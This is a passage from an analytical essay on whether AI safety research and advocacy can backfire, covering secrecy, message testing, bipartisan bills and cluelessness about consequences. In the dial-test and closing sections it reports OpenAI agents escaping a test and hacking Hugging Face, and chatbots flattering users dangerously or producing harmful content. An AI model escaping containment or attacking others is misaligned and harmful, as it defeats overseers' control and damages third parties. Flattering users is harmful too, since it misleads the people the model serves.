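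Secrecy has these drawbacks even when it delays a result only briefly, and the delay ends once somebody else finds the same thing. If five other groups each have an independent 20% chance per year of finding a result, the chance that none of them has found it is 33% after one year and 11% after two.

The essay concludes that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about whether their work speeds up AI. It argues that fear makes people take an uncertain harm seriously while dismissing an equally uncertain benefit. Byrnes agrees that many of the claimed downsides of worrying about this are real, but he rejects the conclusion because some actions speed up AI a great deal for a tiny gain in safety, and nobody can identify them without considering the question. He decides case by case, which he finds stressful, and he expects never to know whether he chose correctly.

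Another commenter thought the effect of safety researchers on capabilities "effectively rounds to zero", with some interpretability work coming closest to an exception. That is plausible for an average researcher, who adds far more to safety than to capabilities on the illustrative figures for weeks gained and lost. It is much less plausible for RLHF. If a few results account for most of the harm, making every project secret would burden hundreds of harmless projects to catch those few. It makes more sense to publish by default and keep secret only the results with an obvious and immediate use in building stronger models. One commenter similarly suggested that people early in their careers have little to worry about and that caution should grow with influence.

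### Whether any of this has prevented harm

There is no well-documented case in which withholding an AI safety result prevented harm. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because outsiders can't see a result that stays secret. The available evidence comes from published results. Guest and colleagues cite the developers of a method for handling longer texts, who wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Secrecy would probably have delayed that method, as it would have delayed H3. But nobody has shown that either one made the most capable systems arrive sooner, so it isn't clear that delaying them would have prevented any harm. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental contributions to capabilities are small, because so many people already work on capabilities deliberately.

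In 2019, OpenAI tried delaying the full release of GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It published increasingly large versions between February and November. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. When OpenAI did so, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the risk may have been small from the start.

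The best evidence that withholding research can work comes from physics. American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, after Szilard's first attempt to arrange this had failed. Enrico Fermi kept quiet about a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Their programme had other troubles, so the secret may not have been decisive. The American physicists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They had a strong reason to cooperate because of the war, few people in the world could have made the measurement, and the secret had to last only five years.

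## Practices for limiting backfire in advocacy

Researchers can sometimes limit harm by withholding a result, but advocates have to be heard to achieve anything, so their precautions concern what they say, whom they work with and how they write the rules they propose. Advocates also depend on one another's judgement. Just as any one research group can publish a dangerous result, one careless campaign can change how politicians see the whole field.

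### Testing messages on both parties

Campaigners test messages on members of both parties because a message that raises average support can still backfire in one party. Suppose a message raises support for AI safety rules by six points among Democrats and lowers it by four among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, average support rises by one point, but the gap between them widens by ten. A campaign that looked only at the average would keep using the message and make AI safety more partisan.

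*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Respondents found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about existential risk least compelling. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

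Ranking messages against each other can't show whether any of them backfires, since the lowest-ranked message may still win people over and the highest-ranked may put some people off. The ranking is also an uncertain guide to what makes people act. Jobs ranked first, but people in focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

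To detect a backfire, researchers have to compare people who saw a message with similar people who didn't, and this takes a large sample. If about half of Republicans support a rule, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point drop in their support requires surveying roughly 2,500 Republicans who see the message and 2,500 who don't. A test on 1,000 people from all parties would probably miss the drop.

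A dial test gives more detail about fewer people. Participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

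The incident may have mattered less than Engagious thinks, because the August script had also changed in other ways, such as admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The summary also leaves out how many people took part and who paid for the research. A more useful finding may be that participants in July supported six specific policies, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures.

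### Messengers, funders and the language of race

Advocates who want to reach Republicans may be tempted to emphasize security. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. For national-security testing of the most capable models, the figures were 65% and 56%. The sample included about 339 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, a gap of less than about ten points could be due to chance, so only the 11-point gap on export controls is reasonably reliable.

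Talk of adversaries can also encourage a race between states, so a message that prevents one kind of backfire may cause another. Advocates may be able to avoid this by answering worries about China with a proposal for an international agreement, without promising to win a race. Some conservative men in the dial tests worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters asked to choose in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation.

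Advocates use trusted messengers to keep a cause from becoming associated with one party, as climate change did when Democrats did most of the talking. In the July test, company leaders were poor messengers to conservatives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a broader attempt, a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters include Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. These allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears, so they may settle for rules that don't address those fears.

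Advocates also pay popular video makers to reach people who would never watch an AI safety group's own videos. The British nonprofit ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. These payments make it more important to disclose funders. If viewers learn later that a campaign paid for a video, they may distrust both the video and its maker. Politicians may also suspect that other public concern is paid for, as Leicht fears. Disclosure doesn't stop opponents from attacking the donors. David Sacks already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

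### Building a bill with both parties

Joint sponsorship gives politicians in each party a reason to defend a bill. A current example is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most capable AI systems. It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026.

The bipartisan AI draft was a compromise. It proposed national safety rules but would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. That ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

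Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft up by subject because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills got through the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

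The bill is strict for one with bipartisan origins. It would require large developers to get independent audits and report serious incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Splitting the draft kept the dispute over state laws from holding up its less controversial parts. But it also made it easier for Congress to ban state laws without passing the FRONTIER Act, which could remove the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and put nothing in their place. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

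Partners in a narrower alliance don't have to agree about extinction, jobs or state laws. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would only require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced another that would ask the government's standards institute for ways to detect and control AI agents. But a small success could use up politicians' interest in the subject, especially if it only produces guidelines.

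Bipartisan support can also be lopsided. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists ten representatives, seven of them Democrats, who asked for quick action in September. Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a Senate vote on their own AI bill. Sponsors from both parties have helped prevent a party-line fight, but they had not produced a law by the election recess. Senators left without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

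### Writing rules that can be corrected

Advocates can also write safeguards into the rules. The table compares five of these safeguards with Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Costs that drive out small companies | Yes. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
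| Staged duties | Heavy demands before companies and regulators are ready | Partly. Duties increase with a company's size, but the main ones all began in January 2026 |
| Review clause | Definitions that go out of date | Yes. A state department recommends changes to the main definitions every year from 2027 |
| Expiry date | A harmful rule that nobody gets round to repealing | No |
| Trigger tied to other countries | Work moving to less careful developers abroad | No |

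Each safeguard has a drawback. A threshold based on computing power may miss a dangerous model that needs less of it. The review clause could lead to a fix, but only if California's legislature acts on the recommendations. Phasing in duties, as Illinois did, delays the protection they offer.

An expiry date helps only if lawmakers can tell good rules from bad ones and renew the good ones. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 30% chance of doing 1 unit of harm a year. If it lasts ten years, its expected value is +4. Now suppose it expires after three years, and lawmakers renew 90% of good rules and 20% of bad ones for the other seven. Its expected value rises to about +5.2. But if lawmakers are so divided that they renew only 40% of good rules and 10% of bad ones, it falls to about +3.

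It matters which part of a law expires. In the Great American AI Act, the three-year limit applies to the ban on state laws, so states get their powers back if Congress is too divided to renew the ban. If the safety rules had a three-year limit, the same deadlock would remove them.

The most direct way to address displacement would be to have a burdensome duty begin only when rival countries accept it too. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. But so few countries can build the most capable AI systems that one refusal could keep the duty from ever starting. A sensible compromise would be to apply lighter duties such as testing immediately, and to make only burdensome ones such as a pause conditional on rivals accepting them.

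### Whether radical groups hurt moderate ones

Careful advocates often fear that less careful ones will discredit them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether this happens in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, but described the second group identically to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

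When the first group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group slightly more. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73.2 among people who read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who read about peaceful ones. The difference was about 0.14 standard deviations in both this experiment and the animal rights one. At that size, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a random person who had read about peaceful ones about 54% of the time. The moderates apparently seemed more reasonable by comparison. The result did not depend on people's political party, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

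Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates, though they greatly reduced support for the group that held them. By analogy, a group that demands an immediate halt to AI but protests peacefully would probably neither help nor harm moderate advocates much.

In other experiments, radical tactics had more consistent effects on support for moderate groups than on support for the cause. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical group increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, while the radicals lost support in an American experiment with 455. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which such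 tactics increased concern about climate change while reducing support for the protesters.

None of these experiments was about AI, and the favourable result may not carry over. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see. They expect the benefit to shrink, or even become a harm, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are one. Leicht fears this will happen in AI safety.

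In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", a word opponents use for both protesters and policy experts.

Moderate groups can set themselves apart more clearly by openly rejecting violence and acting quickly when their own people seem to encourage it. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the remark. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, PauseAI and several other groups forbid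 illegal activity.

### Plain speech and respectability

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying campaign, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that advocates' concern for their reputation has itself done harm. According to Alfour, most voters and politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, but policy groups avoid anything that might sound extreme, as if these people had already heard the arguments and needed careful persuasion. Experts advised ControlAI to discuss current problems instead, saying that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding rules. The group ignored this advice, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 supported its campaign.

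That is good evidence that lawmakers will listen to plain warnings, but weaker evidence that most of them agree. Those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and supporting a campaign is easier than voting for a costly law. The figures also don't include anyone the campaign put off.

Suppose a cautious campaign reaches 20% of lawmakers, persuades half of those it reaches and turns another 5% of those it reaches into opponents. It gains 10% of all lawmakers as supporters and turns 1% into opponents. A blunter campaign reaches 60%, persuades 40% of those it reaches and turns another 30% into opponents, so it gains 24% of all lawmakers as supporters and turns 18% into opponents. The blunt campaign does better by Alfour's way of counting, because it wins more than twice as many supporters. But if each opponent can cancel out a supporter, the cautious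 campaign does better, with a net gain of 9 percentage points compared with 6.

People who want a broader movement disagree with both the cautious experts and Alfour. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever groups organise will shape the result. He would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because he thinks conversations about extinction don't bring hundreds of people to a protest. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Leicht replies that such a coalition would eventually drop extinction risk from its agenda. Some supporters of a pause worry more about starting a race between governments.

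The message tests support McCoy on where to begin, but they don't show that advocates should keep quiet about extinction. The theme least likely to get people to sign a petition may still not drive anyone away. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, although people tend to agree with statements presented this way. Support for drastic measures can look stronger than it is. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems, but only 21% did when they could choose mandatory safety standards instead.

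Leading with jobs can also backfire if the speaker's real worry is extinction, because an audience that finds out may feel deceived. The August dial test avoided this by starting with present problems, moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and then stating the catastrophic risks openly. Campaigners could test the same approach on politicians by randomly choosing which lawmakers to brief first, then comparing both groups' statements and votes, including those of lawmakers who refused a meeting.

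## Whether the sign of such work can be estimated at all

An experiment can measure how a briefing changes a lawmaker's vote, but no experiment can measure all the effects of a campaign or research programme. People have to judge whether the overall effect is good or bad by weighing what they know. Holden Karnofsky thinks the odds of doing good are only slightly better than even, but he still does the work. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the problem, thinks nobody can work out the sign without making an arbitrary choice. Their critics think careful estimates can tell us more about the sign than either of them allows.

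### Odds barely better than even

In July 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky whether the odds that a well-defined AI safety project would help were more like 60/40 or 51/49. Karnofsky said they were worse than 51/49 and nearer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount. He thinks people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the odds get closer to even as they learn of more considerations. Something as trivial as a good safety researcher annoying the wrong person at the wrong time could decide the outcome.

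A project that is only slightly more likely to help than harm can still be valuable when the stakes are enormous. If a project does *V* units of good with probability *p* and *V* units of harm otherwise, its expected value is (2*p* − 1)*V*. When *p* is 51%, that is 2% of *V*, so a project with 1,000 units at stake is worth 20 units, twice as much as one certain to do 10 units of good. Karnofsky describes AI safety as 51/49 on what may be the most important thing that ever happens to humanity.

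But work with a 51% chance of doing good has negative expected value if the possible harm is more than about 4% larger than the possible good. At 50.1%, the margin is 0.4%, and nobody can estimate the effects of AI safety work that precisely. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but this uncertainty is one reason he doesn't think it is orders of magnitude more important than other causes. He wouldn't tell someone with an excellent opportunity in global poverty to do mediocre AI work they disliked.

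Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds should be better for many projects together, because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. If the projects are independent, 100 of them have about a 54% chance of doing good overall, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. But if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail, however many there are.

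The odds also depend on how far ahead one looks. Wiblin thought 60/40 odds were reasonable for some technical work if people judged it 20 to 50 years later, though he expected most of it to make no difference. Karnofsky largely agreed, but said most people enter the field because they want to improve the next several billion years. Asking whether a project raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe is closer to Wiblin's question, and easier to answer than asking how it affects the next several billion years.

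### Unknown effects that balance and those that do not

A project can have almost even odds of doing good and still have a clearly positive expected value. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why with the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help. Such effects don't fade with time and are very unlikely to cancel out exactly, so even a kind act is about as likely to make history worse as better.

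This doesn't change the act's expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Suppose a project has a known benefit of 1 unit and unknown effects that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 units. It has a 50.4% chance of doing good overall, but its expected value is still +1 unit. Karnofsky's odds could therefore be right without putting the sign of the expected value in doubt.

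In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect an action's wider effects to be better than the alternative's, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. We can't assume that these arguments cancel out, because they aren't mirror images like the two stories about the dictator. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

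Much of the bad luck in AI safety involves simple cluelessness. For example, a chance meeting with an official is as likely to go well as badly. The main backfire channels all involve complex cluelessness, because in each there is a known way for the work to do harm and a different reason to expect it to do good.

| Channel | Reason to expect harm | Reason to expect good |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research makes AI more useful | It attracts money and competitors | Harder alignment work may depend on it |
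| Safety findings advance capabilities | Dangerous AI arrives sooner | The same findings help people check AI systems |
| Researchers fix visible safety problems | Developers release systems before anyone solves the unseen problems | Developers might have released them without the fix |
| Alignment gives people reliable control of AI | They can use it to seize power | AI is less likely to seize power itself |
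| Warnings draw attention to AI | More people race to build it | Competitors take the danger seriously and negotiate |
| One party adopts AI safety | The other party turns against it | The cause gains votes and a place on the agenda |
| Companies shape the rules | Weak rules replace strong ones | Some of their changes make the rules workable |
| Rules restrict careful developers | Less careful developers take over the work | The work that stays becomes safer |

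### When the expected value is a range

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the benefits and harms of AI safety work precisely enough to tell whether its expected value is positive or negative. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks compiled by DiGiovanni, includes Wiblin's observation that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

Someone who cannot justify one exact probability can use all the probabilities they find reasonable, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. Suppose a project either succeeds and does 10 units of good, or backfires and does 10 units of harm. If the evidence rules out a chance of success below 35% or above 75%, but doesn't favour any figure in between, the project's expected value ranges from −3 to +5.

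The midpoint of a range of chances depends on whether the range is written as probabilities or as odds. The midpoint of 35% to 75% is 55%, which gives an expected value of +1. Written as odds of success, the same range runs from about 0.54 to 3, and its midpoint corresponds to a 64% chance of success and an expected value of +2.8. Written as odds of failure, it runs from about 0.33 to 1.86, and its midpoint corresponds to a 48% chance of success and an expected value of about −0.5. The same evidence therefore supports funding the project under the first two calculations but not under the third.

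When some reasonable probabilities favor funding a project and others favor declining, what a funder should do depends on their decision rule. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every reasonable probability, so the funder may either fund the project or decline. Under the strictest, an option is acceptable only if it is at least as good as every alternative at every reasonable probability, so neither choice is acceptable. Greaves finds another rule more promising, under which it is indeterminate whether either choice is acceptable. She thinks this best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

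Making this project 1 unit better in every case moves its range to between −2 and +6, which still includes zero, so the improvement doesn't settle which choice is better. Even a small improvement would settle it if the two choices were equally good, so they are not.

DiGiovanni's full argument also includes effects that nobody has thought of yet. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, from June 2026, he considers choosing between actions for the sake of everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He thinks that to justify preferring one action on this basis, we would need grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up every possible consequence would prefer it. He concludes that we have no such justification for preferring any action to any other, because our understanding of the consequences is too crude. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

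If DiGiovanni is right, his argument applies to both technical work and advocacy. Research that made AGI easier to control reduced total risk by eight percentage points in one earlier example and raised it by two in another, depending on the danger of misuse. A rule that stopped a fifth of careful developers' work changed risk by between −30% and +6%, depending on who took over the work and how other developers reacted. Technical researchers also face political uncertainty because, as Karnofsky points out, governments will respond to how easy alignment research makes the problem look.

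### Improving the estimates

Studying one channel at a time can narrow the range. If new evidence showed that the project in the example had at least a 55% chance of success, its expected value would range from +1 to +5, so its sign would clearly be positive. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. The cheap testing rule in the earlier example reduces risk even if all the work it stops moves elsewhere, unless the new developers are about six times as dangerous as the original ones.

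This reply directly challenges DiGiovanni's claim that our understanding is too crude. It works best for limited questions, such as how a testing law will affect the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years. It works less well when the question includes effects nobody has discovered. If those effects could add anything from −4 to +4, a range of +1 to +5 becomes −3 to +9.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Nate Soares have each argued that undiscovered effects should cancel out in expectation because we don't know whether they are good or bad, which would make them a case of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, and that we tend to notice some kinds of effect more than others. He thinks these clues point in various directions, so assuming an exact balance would be as arbitrary as assuming anything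 else.

The history of AI safety gives DiGiovanni only a little support. He uses early warnings about AI as an example of work that seemed good until people learned more. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from July 2026, a questioner replied that Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, so people had misjudged a danger they already knew about. Landau-Taylor recalls two leaders of the movement agreeing in 2013 that warnings might speed up research, which supports the questioner. DiGiovanni answered that people had known about the danger only in outline and had not seen the specific ways it could happen.

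The questioner also thought that the considerations effective altruists discuss today are mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. If so, there may be fewer surprises left than DiGiovanni fears. But ten years is a short test for claims about the distant future. Another participant gave the example of gunpowder, discovered by people who were seeking eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war.

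DiGiovanni accepts that enough information and good enough theory would end our cluelessness, but he thinks the standard for both is very high. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reply from August 2026, calls it strange that such a high standard would leave us unable to justify even learning more. It concedes that new information can sometimes widen a range of probabilities and that learning takes time people could spend on something else, but it questions why learning should be so much less reliable here than in other fields.

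Another way to answer the argument is to reject imprecise probabilities. In a discussion titled *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a commenter argues that a rational person should always have a single probability, however uncertain they are. Every project then has a definite expected value, and Greaves allows that this view may be correct. But two funders with the same evidence may settle on probabilities that give a project's expected value opposite signs, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

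Some critics accept imprecise probabilities but think they can still guide choices. *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* (2026) argues that we can rule out some options because they are not the best at any reasonable probability. Suppose a second project's expected value rises steadily from −2 to +1 as the chance of success rises from 35% to 75%. Tossing a coin to decide between the first project and no project has an expected value that rises steadily from −1.5 to +2.5 over the same range, so it is always better than the second project. The second project is therefore a poor choice, although we still don't know whether to fund the first.

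Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposes judging how strongly the evidence favours one action rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The first project scores 1/4 = 0.25 against doing nothing, and a score above 1 would mean it was better at every reasonable probability. But the score depends heavily on where the range ends. If someone persuaded the funder that a 20% chance of success was also reasonable, the range would become −6 to +5 and the score would turn negative.

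Both essays won prizes in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which attracted 76 entries. According to *Results*, the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds, and the judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding critique. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict on his argument was not independent.

### The uncertainty of doing nothing

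Declining to act also has an uncertain sign. If funding the project is between 3 units worse and 5 units better than declining, then declining is between 5 units worse and 3 units better than funding. This symmetry means that DiGiovanni's argument is no reason to stop working on AI safety, but it doesn't refute the argument. He accepts that people have to choose something, but replies that this doesn't tell them which choice is better.

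The argument may still change what people do. In the discussion of *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reader who works on animal welfare said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety if they had not read DiGiovanni's essays. Other values might justify choosing animal welfare over AI safety, but cluelessness alone can't, because the total effect of animal welfare work is also uncertain.

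One commenter on DiGiovanni's summary suggested carrying on as before. If DiGiovanni is wrong, the action you thought best is still the best, and if he is right, no alternative is better, so you lose nothing by taking it. This is a reasonable way to choose when no other moral reasons apply, but they often do. One of the competition's judges gave the example of someone who works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be the best choice under one reasonable set of probabilities and a terrible one under another. The judge was reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views.

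Critics also object that this kind of doubt would paralyse every large undertaking. Greaves points out that governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and people choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, face good arguments on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary, and she thinks being paralysed every time is close to an illness. Taking the doubt seriously everywhere would therefore be very impractical, but that doesn't show the doubt is mistaken.

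Richard Ngo has made a stronger version of the objection. He argues that crude understanding can't be enough to make a choice unjustifiable, because people also rely on crude models and overlook things in ordinary decisions, where we don't usually think they are clueless. DiGiovanni replies that understanding is too crude when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. By that standard, people have to check each project and each question separately. For example, they may be able to judge how a cheap testing law would affect the risk of catastrophe this decade, even if they can't judge how a ten-year pause would affect all future generations.

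## Arguments that one side is the safer bet

Funders who can't tell whether each project would do more good than harm may still want to know which kind of work is less likely to backfire. Researchers can point to campaigns that turned a political party against a cause, and advocates to alignment research that helped sell chatbots. The table compares the two kinds of work on five measures.

| Measure | Technical alignment work | Governance advocacy | Which looks safer |
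|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the possible harm | Tiny for most projects, large for a few | Small for most campaigns, large if a bad law passes | Technical work, for a typical project |
| Ease of reversal | Nobody can withdraw a published idea | Lawmakers can repeal a rule, but a party's hostility may last | Advocacy, for the rules themselves |
| Speed of feedback | Fast on whether a method works, slow on its wider effects | Fast on votes and opinion, slow on what a law does | About equal |
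| Organised opponents | Few | Well-funded political groups and rival governments | Technical work |
| Whether others would have done it anyway | Often, if it improves products | Less often | Neither |

Most papers and most campaigns change very little. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an average safety researcher's year of work brings dangerous AI closer by less than half an hour, even if it helps capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities research does. But RLHF contributed to a product that may have brought AGI weeks closer, and a badly written federal law would affect every American developer at once. A typical research project carries less risk, but it isn't clear that the worst research project would do less damage than the worst law.

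OpenAI could not have taken RLHF back after publishing it. Governments can undo rules, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. However, a campaign may change how a party sees an issue, and repealing a law does not reverse that. Democrats and Republicans were far apart on climate change by 2008 and still are.

Researchers learn quickly whether a method works, but its wider effects take longer to judge. OpenAI only had to ask contractors whether they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but Christiano and Habryka were still arguing in 2023 about the effects of research that began in 2017. Advocates also learn quickly whether a bill has passed, but the Illinois audit law doesn't take effect until 2028, so its effects will take longer to judge too.

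The clearest difference is that governance advocacy faces organized opposition. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and no comparable group campaigns against interpretability. But opponents also look for mistakes. Technology executives complained about vague auditing standards before Illinois passed its law. The early critics of RLHF, by contrast, were a few people on a forum, and the companies that profited from it had little reason to listen to them.

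If there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have done the same work at the same time, its expected benefit or harm falls to a fifth. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies have commercial reasons to tackle all the alignment problems he was discussing. Few companies have a commercial reason to campaign for rules that cost them money, so advocates are more likely than alignment researchers to be responsible for the results of their work, good or bad.

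Technical work looks safer on two measures and advocacy on one, but counting measures is a poor way to decide between them because one irreversible mistake could matter more than everything else in the table.

### The case for technical work

The best argument that technical work is the safer bet is that each contribution is small, neither political party opposes it, and other researchers can check the results. If an interpretability method proves useless, researchers can try another, and the failure won't have changed lawmakers' views on AI safety.

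But small contributions can add up to great harm if they all push in the same direction. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 paper on RLHF's limitations, thinks some alignment research does this. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said he would probably press a button that halted research on scalable oversight and "superalignment", which means getting AI systems that are smarter than humans to do what their creators want. He also supports a pause in AI development, so he objects to this research because he thinks it makes AI more dangerous, not because he wants AI to advance faster.

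Casper's main argument draws on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because they were cheaper to run. Similarly, alignment research may make each AI system safer but encourage companies to deploy many more of them. Suppose companies deploy ten powerful systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident, so the expected number of accidents is 0.2. If research halves the risk per system and companies respond by deploying 30, the expected number rises to 0.3. In this example, the research backfires if the number of systems more than doubles.

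Casper finds it plausible that this is already happening but gives no measurement. The history of chatbots offers some support, since their use increased enormously after their behaviour improved. But most of that use was harmless, and his argument depends on how many more dangerous systems companies deploy. His objection also applies much more strongly to research that makes powerful systems easier to sell than to research that finds reasons not to release them.

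### The case for advocacy

The best argument for advocacy is that it can slow AI development, which gives everyone more time, including alignment researchers. A campaign for slower development also doesn't make any company's chatbot more useful. Advocates start with public support, since nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

Casper adds that many failures so far could have been prevented without new research. His three examples from 2025 and early 2026 are ChatGPT flattering users to a dangerous degree, Grok praising Hitler, and Grok letting users create nude images of real people. He thinks researchers understood how to prevent all three by the end of 2023, so the problem was that companies didn't apply that knowledge, which rules could have made them do.

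These examples may be a poor guide to more capable systems. Casper pointed out that none of them involved an AI agent carrying out a complex task, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Better rules might have forced OpenAI to isolate its agents properly, but someone would still have needed to know how.

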